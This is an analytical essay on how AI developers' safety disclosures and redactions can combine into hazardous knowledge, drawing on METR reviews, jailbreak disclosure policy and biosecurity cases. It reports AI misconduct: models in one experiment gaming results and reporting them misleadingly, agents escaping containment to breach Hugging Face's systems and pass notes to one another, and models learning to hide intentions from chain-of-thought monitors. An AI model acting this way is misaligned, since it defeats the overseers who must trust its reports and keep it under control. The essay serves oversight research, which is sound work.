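A competitor can use compute estimates to plan. If Larch's model took 6 × 10^25 operations and a rival needed 2 × 10^26 to match it, the rival learns that a better method exists and might move staff from buying chips to looking for it. In Bostrom's terms this is an idea hazard, and Kaplan's statement about 10^26 operations gave every other developer a similar hint.

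The replication of OpenAI's o1 is a useful case of how much such a hint can help a competent rival, though the effect is hard to measure. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 as a model that reasons at length before answering. It said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published charts showing that scores rose with both more training and more time spent reasoning. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

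Many outside researchers guessed that o1 searched through branching lines of reasoning, or that a second model had graded each step. In January 2025, about four months after o1's preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable scores on many tests, and a paper explaining how it was built. DeepSeek had tried both ideas without much success. It succeeded with a simpler method, reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers.

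OpenAI's announcement showed that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning, but not which version of it worked. DeepSeek's paper removed most of that uncertainty. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that solved number puzzles. This was far easier than building R1, so their speed isn't directly comparable to DeepSeek's, but the published method clearly made the technique available to people who could never have found it by themselves.

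The case doesn't show how much time OpenAI's announcement saved DeepSeek. DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning and had published its algorithm in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview. It might have built something like R1 without the announcement.

### Learning how

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested the gap between knowing a goal and finding a method. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for the later stages of training, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours of chip time, and no internet access.

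Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, then reported the results misleadingly.

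Epoch AI also tested models that did know the method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper during training. Astra did best and partially reconstructed SDPO, while Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. In another test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

Knowing the published method therefore helped but wasn't enough, at least for these models. A paper leaves out many small choices its writers made, and someone who chooses differently can get a worse result. The evidence is limited to one technique and a few models. The comparison was also between models that knew nothing of SDPO and models that had read the paper, whereas a competitor who reads a compute figure or a benchmark score knows more than the first group and less than the second. Human researchers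 at a rival laboratory would also bring their own unpublished experience.

In a related experiment, Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work offline on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the winning runs all resembled published ones. A capable rival can probably make similar progress by recombining published techniques, regardless of what a developer withholds.

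Outsiders can analyse a company's research progress even when much of the evidence is redacted. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted much of the evidence because it "could accelerate other AI developers". In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli, an outsider, started from METR's public estimate that AI itself accounted for 80% of the acceleration. He assumed that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and used a public formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On those assumptions, AI's share falls below 50%.

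If Tadepalli is right, a rival should spend more on computing power for experiments. But he based his conclusion on Anthropic's incentives and didn't need the redacted evidence to reach it. The conclusion also doesn't tell a rival which experiments to run.

### Distillation, staff moves and leaks

Competitors can learn from each other more directly, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train smaller open models, which became much better at mathematics. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

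Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. The competitor needs only access to the product, so withholding compute figures and test results doesn't prevent this. Hiding the raw reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, is a better-targeted defence, since detailed reasoning is especially useful for training. Limiting suspicious accounts also helps. The competitor still needs a good model to start from, and abilities that don't show in the outputs are harder to transfer.

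People who change jobs can take the method itself with them. In 2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, including contributors to o1. California, where many of the leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still applies, but people will remember which approaches failed, and that may be the most useful thing they know. A rival that had known from the start that branching search wouldn't work could have saved months on its own version of o1.

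Leaks can reveal more than outsiders could infer. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted the model's parameters online, and anyone could then run it without knowing how Meta had trained it. A year later, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

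These channels give well-connected rivals more information to start with. A laboratory that has just hired one of Larch's senior engineers probably knows the chip count already and would learn nothing from its publication. A new company with no such hires might find the count useful for planning, but would still need the chips and a working method. The disclosure most likely to help both is a specific research result, such as a list of the training methods Larch tried and abandoned, which would be useful even without other facts to combine it with.

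## Hazardous knowledge assembled from safety disclosures

Someone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack needs a model that is good at the right task and a way of getting it to help. A developer's safety documents can contain clues to both. A list of failed training methods would be of little use to such an attacker, who doesn't need to build a model, though it would help a rival company.

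Suppose an AI company called Larch tests its new model on ten kinds of hacking task and reports that it does very well on one of them. In a separate safeguards report, Larch says that its strictest monitoring covers four of its five products. Academics then publish a comparison of four ways of getting past safeguards and find that only one works on the type of safeguard Larch uses. None of these documents explains how to attack anything, but an attacker who reads all three knows what to ask for, which product to use and which method to try.

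If exactly one combination of task, product and method works, an attacker who has read none of the documents faces 200 possibilities (10 × 5 × 4). How much the documents help depends on how many attempts Larch allows before closing the attacker's account.

| Documents read | Combinations left | Chance of success, one attempt | Chance of success, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
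| Test results | 20 | 5% | 25% |
| Test results and safeguards report | 4 | 25% | 100% |
| All three | 1 | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who has five attempts and has read the other two documents gains nothing from the academic paper. With unlimited attempts, the attacker would eventually succeed without reading anything, and the documents would only save time. Larch can therefore make its disclosures less useful to attackers by closing suspicious accounts sooner, although attackers can often open new ones.

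The example probably overstates the value of the test results. Most attackers start with a goal, and they can find out whether a model is good at something by asking it. The results matter more to someone who hasn't chosen a method, because they point to the most promising one. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Customers and regulators can use the same documents to press Larch to monitor its fifth product.

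There is some evidence that published techniques can be combined to get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak does this for a wide variety of harmful requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes research by one of its two writers that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models tested. The article doesn't report how well each technique worked alone, so one of them may account for most of the success.

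### What developers publish and hold back

Developers' main public statements about biological risk tend to be broad conclusions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes several from that year. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. An attacker learns from such statements that a model may be worth trying, but not which questions it answers well.

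Researchers also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The public test WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions that experts designed to be related to biological threats but safe to publish. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested their own models with it and released the models and code. The test's creators share a related collection of biology documents only with people who register. The questions may be harmless individually, but together they show which topics experts thought worth testing, a small disclosure similar to a weapons laboratory's list of the published papers it trusts.

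Developers are more secretive about jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paid outside researchers to find jailbreaks that produced help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covered every prompt, output and finding, and Anthropic's covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

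Anthropic had much looser rules for jailbreaks that got Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone could report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The US government had reportedly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its hacking abilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser rules to this outside pressure.

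The usual justification for keeping a jailbreak secret is that attackers could exploit it before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but argue that permanent secrecy protects the companies' reputations more than it protects the public. Both test models for jailbreaks, so they have an interest in being free to publish. They are right that a fix removes much of the reason for hiding that a jailbreak existed. But it doesn't make the model's answers safe to publish, because instructions for making a weapon still work after the developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced them.

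A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model. This is a reason to keep the method from the public for longer and an equally good reason to tell the other company, but the agreements don't clearly allow researchers to tell other companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They don't trace either to published test results or safeguard descriptions, so neither is a documented case of harm from combining AI safety disclosures.

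### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish a dangerous finding without its methods concerned H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked an independent committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether the journals should publish them.

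In December 2011, all 23 members of the board voted that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments (Holtcamp, *One Study, Two Paths*, 2012). *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (National Academies, 2013) reprints the board's explanation that the basic result would warn the world to prepare for a pandemic, while the methods could help someone cause one. The government planned to give the details privately to researchers who needed them.

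In February 2012, the World Health Organization convened 22 experts and officials, who read both the full and redacted versions of the papers. They concluded that redaction wasn't viable. The researchers had used standard methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing without much difficulty. Health agencies needed to know the specific mutations in order to watch for them in wild viruses, and nobody had a practical way to send that information to laboratories worldwide and keep it confidential.

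The board met again in March to consider revised papers and new information, some of it classified. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also gave weight to disease surveillance, and feared that redaction would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term, and doubted that surveillance systems could soon make much use of the mutations.

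One board member, Ken Berns, gave Holtcamp a more practical explanation. He said there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The papers and the evidence had both changed before the board reversed its recommendation, so the reversal doesn't show that the first recommendation was wrong on the facts the board had at the time. The majority still favored withholding some information, and said that Fouchier's paper should not include anything further that would enable someone to build a virus with both dangerous properties. If each property is much less dangerous without the other, much of the danger depends on combining the missing information with what the journals published, and protecting the missing information may be enough.

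The bird flu case is only a partial guide to AI tests. Surveillance laboratories needed the mutations, but a government can learn a lot about a model's safety from how often testers got past its safeguards and how serious the results were, without seeing the prompts. Researchers who want to check the tests do need the methods. The objection about standard methods also applies to AI, because an expert who knows them may be able to guess what a redacted evaluation left out.

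The board's review also came very late, since a finished manuscript is extremely difficult to control. A US policy of March 2012 therefore required agencies to review certain research on dangerous pathogens before and during the work. Such reviews needn't affect much research. Holtcamp describes a survey of 3,444 progress reports in which an initial screening flagged 2.9% for possible misuse. But reviewers can't foresee every combination. A security review would probably have passed the thesis that Arthur Galston, a botany student, published in 1943 on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used his findings to develop the defoliant Agent Orange.

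### Whether AI makes assembly cheap

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed about three person-years to design a nuclear weapon from public literature. Dangerous details in biology may also be scattered across thousands of papers that almost nobody has the time and skill to read. A language model can read far more of them, so facts that were safe because they were hard to collect may no longer be safe.

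Researchers have measured this effect for personal information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an AI agent that profiles people, starting with a person's name and main affiliation. The agent searches the web, extracts facts from promising results, and corrects earlier entries when it finds better evidence. It then looks for gaps in the profile and searches again to fill them. The first test covered 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part.

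| Profiler | Time per person | Facts found per person | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% | – |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% | 3% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% | 30% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 14 minutes | 101 | 79% | 3% |

The paper's headline claim is over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but the cost figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes. Much of the gain came from repeated searching. With web search and reasoning but without the agent, GPT-4o found only nine facts per person. In a second test, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked their own profiles. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, found an average of 68 facts about each volunteer in about six minutes, with 92% accuracy.

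Many of the facts were accomplishments or online accounts, which take little piecing together. But some profiles did show the mosaic effect. The agent used one volunteer's public posts about cafés and restaurants to work out their weekly commute between two cities, the location of their family home and their approximate wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post contained this information.

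The computer scientists were easy targets because a lot of information about academics is public. A profile of 96 facts at 93% accuracy also contains about seven errors, and the person using it doesn't know which facts are wrong. But the models are now old, and a newer one would probably do better.

Chen and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse tasks that invade privacy. The models almost never refused, apparently because each stage looked like routine work, such as rating a search result or summarising a page. This resembles what KC and colleagues call compositional harm.

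Agents can also pool information without anyone asking them to. KC and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their containment during an internal cybersecurity test and used publicly visible login details to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents had also left notes in an outside storage service, where agents working on different tasks found them. Exposed passwords are dangerous on their own, so the incident only partly illustrates the mosaic effect. But the notes let an agent use another's discovery without repeating the work, and a review of one agent's task might have missed the connection.

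### Inference from training data

Developers can try to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous fact by removing it from the training data, but hints may remain in other documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could combine such hints during training in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between places given made-up names, such as "City 50337", and real cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement was enough to identify the place behind a made-up name. When the model was later asked which city a name stood for, it answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

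In other tasks, models worked out the bias of a coin from individual flips, or a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks both attempted. But the results were unreliable for complicated patterns, and Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety.

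Later experiments found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions one in which models trained to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risky, without having been trained on that description. This is still far from working out a laboratory method deleted from the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biology that could be misused. The models did poorly on the WMDP-Bio questions and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. Evidently, they had not inferred much of it from the remaining text. However, the models were small, and the strictest filter was designed to remove more than necessary. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage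 of training, probably including many from which the knowledge could have been inferred.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt. A model with a search tool can therefore find and combine public documents even if it never saw them in training. Current agents can search and reason at length, so this is a more practical way to assemble hazardous knowledge than silent inference during training.

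### Knowledge and laboratory skill

Collecting the right facts is only part of carrying out an attack, especially in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All participants could use the internet, and one group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The trial therefore compared scattered public information with the same information plus an AI system to assemble and explain it.

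The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps, but none of the differences in task success was statistically significant in the main analysis. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

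Some of the difficulty came from the models' advice, which often got genetic sequences and materials wrong in ways novices were poorly equipped to notice. Physical technique was another obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show techniques that are hard to describe.

The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The companies have since released much stronger models, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do in late 2026, and even weaker evidence about what an experienced biologist could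 do.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. A better-informed attacker would still have to solve those problems.

The trial is a published safety evaluation. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security approved publication after assessing the risks. Someone planning misuse could learn from the results at which stages most novices fail. But developers and governments also learned that high scores on written biology tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory, which the written tests alone couldn't have shown.

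The results don't carry over to hacking, which needs no laboratory. An AI agent can run code, see at once whether it worked and try again, so a set of published facts about a computer system may be much closer to a usable attack than a set of facts about a biological virus. But attackers can't use a software flaw on systems whose owners have installed a fix, so delaying publication for a few months can remove much of the danger.

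## Redactions in AI risk reports and outside reviews

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would matter more as models improved. Three years earlier, OpenAI had published the parameter count, training tokens and training compute of GPT-3.

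OpenAI was more open about testing. It published exam scores and a long system card, and it let a team at the Alignment Research Center test whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources. That team became the independent evaluator METR later that year. OpenAI also said it planned to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing secrecy against the scientific value of openness.

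One chart in the report nearly revealed GPT-4's training compute. It was meant to show that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, the largest of which used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI plotted each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see the trend without learning the total. But anyone who learns the compute of a single small model on the chart can work out the rest. If a former employee revealed that the largest of the small models took 2 × 10^21 operations, readers could combine that remark, which OpenAI could not control, with the chart and calculate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25.

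### METR's review of the 2025 pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with some passages redacted, along with an outside opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own, against their developer's intentions, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the models deployed by that summer.

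METR had received a draft in August, along with the proposed redactions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it judged the redactions by four criteria, which Anthropic had asked it to apply:

- Scope: what kinds of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
- Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
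- Materiality: whether any redaction bore on METR's own disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that the unmarked text was complete.

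Anthropic justified the redactions as preventing misuse or protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that everything removed fit one of these reasons, and that the details would plausibly help competitors. It found the balance reasonable because, in each case, publishing the information would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have made things worse.

Only a few of the redactions mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and part of the evidence was a redacted estimate of the increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it reflects better methods as well as more chips. METR also relied on redacted details of how Opus 4.1 differed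 from Opus 4. It thought Anthropic was right to redact both but recommended that the public version at least summarise what was missing. The final report stated that METR had received the estimate but did not give the number.

The effective-compute figure could plausibly be part of a mosaic, although METR didn't describe it that way. If Larch, the fictional developer, announced that its new model represented 12 times the effective compute of its last one, and outsiders knew that training it took 4 times as many operations, they could divide 12 by 4 and conclude that better methods supplied the remaining factor of 3. They couldn't work that out from either figure alone. But if their estimate of the increase in operations could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, the contribution from better methods could be anything from 1 (no improvement) to 9. How much the announcement reveals therefore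 depends on how well Larch has hidden its training compute.

The review also uncovered an error that readers of the public version could not have found. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and overseers who read its reasoning will then miss them. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

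METR still had to take a good deal of Anthropic's information on trust. It could not directly verify the effective-compute estimate, and it managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers, which remain unpublished. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for confidential material before publication but made no changes.

Redactions to METR's work on OpenAI's models that year were also minor. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that its evaluation of GPT-5 omitted details of a similar checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of these omissions affected the conclusions.

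### Evidence that never reached the page

In 2026, the number of redactions became a poor measure of how much AI risk reports withheld. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version lacked. Two months later it reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating research, and found no specific redactions to comment on. But METR noted that this section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey that the report only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not review whether Anthropic should have left it out.

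This mattered because METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It thought the survey results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Black bars at least show readers where something is missing, but when a company only describes its evidence in a sentence, there is nothing to redact, and readers may have less to check than in a heavily redacted report.

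Redaction doesn't always seriously hinder outside assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape their developers' control. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

### Two reviews of the August report

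Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the filter failure, which had lasted about eleven months, and the existence of an unreleased model. So Anthropic did not redact everything embarrassing or commercially interesting. But in two reviews that autumn, METR found that unpublished material changed how it read the company's public claims.

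The October review dealt with misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

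Examples like these are among the hardest cases for any redaction policy. A detailed account of how a model evaded a monitor could help someone defeat the monitor, which is a good reason to hide the details. But readers of a risk report need to know that the monitor is weaker than it appears. METR was able to report this weakness without the examples, and Anthropic's public version could have done the same.

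METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was about how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had shared a private version of the risk report, which differed from the public version on this point.

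*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

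Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The public sentence was literally consistent with the central estimate, but it left out Anthropic's view that the true figure might be on the other side of 2. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

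Competition is a weak explanation for this omission. A rival that read "not yet by a factor of 2" already knew that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal, and the missing caveat contained no method it could copy. The caveat would mainly have helped people who wanted to know whether Anthropic should be taking the precautions that go with the threshold. Anthropic may have just simplified the text for a wider audience, but readers still didn't get the caveat.

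### The November assessment of research acceleration

On 5 November 2026, METR published both its review of the risk report's section on automated research and a broader assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the broader assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on headcount and AI use, training compute broken down by area, measurements from different stages of training, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of this access as unprecedented. But Anthropic could decline requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment.

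METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how much the estimate varies with the method. Anthropic's benchmark index is its version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score.

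| Basis for the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The overall judgement also drew on evidence the public can't see. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items it couldn't discuss were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

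These redactions were larger than those of 2025, but they do not clearly show that Anthropic had become more secretive, because the subject had changed. The pilot report argued that a particular model was not dangerous, and much of the evidence came from tests of its behaviour. The later assessment was about how quickly Anthropic was getting better at building models, and almost any detailed answer to that question is also a commercial secret. METR had also seen much more. An evaluator who sees 100 findings and publishes 40 leaves out 60% of them, but still tells the public far more than one who sees 10 and publishes 9.

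The redactions still make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. Someone who doubts the factor of 2 can look at the benchmark scores and see that other reasonable methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The redacted evidence doesn't seem to have narrowed that range very much, although METR's range of unsurprising values isn't strictly comparable with it. Outsiders have much more difficulty checking METR's explanation of the acceleration. METR attributed roughly 80% of it to AI, with substantial uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone worried about runaway progress, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind it.

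Publishing everything would not have settled these questions. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. But review by more experts is most useful when evidence is ambiguous.

An evaluator's independence matters more when readers have to trust its judgement. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The same risk is a reason for some caution about its favourable verdict on the 2025 redactions, although the criticisms it published in 2026 suggest it was willing to take that risk.

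As part of the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. A reader who looked only at the table of redacted evidence could miss this gap, because there was no finding to redact.

### When describing a gap reveals what is in it

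METR observed that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Any honest redaction involves this problem, because readers need to know roughly what is missing to judge how much it matters, but each extra detail makes the missing information easier to guess.

Say an evaluator has learned that Larch's progress is limited by a shortage of difficult biology problems for training, and Larch wants to keep this from competitors. The evaluator could describe the redaction in three ways:

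- "Larch removed one finding." This reveals almost nothing, but readers can't tell whether the finding was important.
- "Larch removed a finding about what limits its progress." Readers now know that the finding matters.
- "Larch removed a finding about the supply of training problems in one science." This gives most of the secret away by itself.

The middle version is safe for most readers to see, but a competitor might learn more from it. Suppose the competitor has noticed that Larch recently advertised for forty biologists to write exam questions. The advertisement alone could mean that Larch was planning a product for universities. Together with the evaluator's description of the gap, it suggests what the bottleneck is. The evaluator may never have seen the advertisement, and so could not have known that the description would reveal this.

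The presence of a redaction can be informative. If evaluators mention redactions only when a developer has hidden something important, competitors can infer from a report without such a note that there was nothing important to hide. US agencies that refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists are dealing with a similar problem. METR includes a redaction statement in its reports even when little is missing, which helps a bit because readers can no longer infer anything from the presence of the statement.

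The headings that Bot Mutiny reports from METR's table are about as general as the middle description. They reveal that Anthropic measures algorithmic progress, has studied its bottlenecks and makes forecasts. A competent rival would have assumed all of this anyway, so the table is unlikely to have done Anthropic much harm. It is unclear from METR's remark about the hard cases whether a clearer description would have given the secret away by itself or only in combination with other facts the reader knew, as the mosaic effect requires.

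### Which redactions depend on combinations

OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in its explanations since then cited competition and safety in general terms as reasons for withholding information. Neither argued that it was withholding harmless facts because of what they might reveal together. The reasons they gave could cover facts that are valuable alone, facts that are valuable only in combination, or a mixture. The kind of information withheld gives some indication of which is more likely.

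| Information withheld | Reason given | What the case for withholding seems to rest on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's architecture and training method | Competition and safety | Mostly single items |
| GPT-4's training compute | Competition and safety | Unclear |
| How Anthropic filters data and trains models (2025) | Misuse or commercial sensitivity | Single items |
| Increase in effective compute for Opus 4 (2025) | Misuse or commercial sensitivity | Possibly a combination |
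| Details of Anthropic's bottlenecks (2026) | Could accelerate other developers | Probably single items |
| Intermediate measures and algorithmic progress (2026) | Could accelerate other developers | Unclear |

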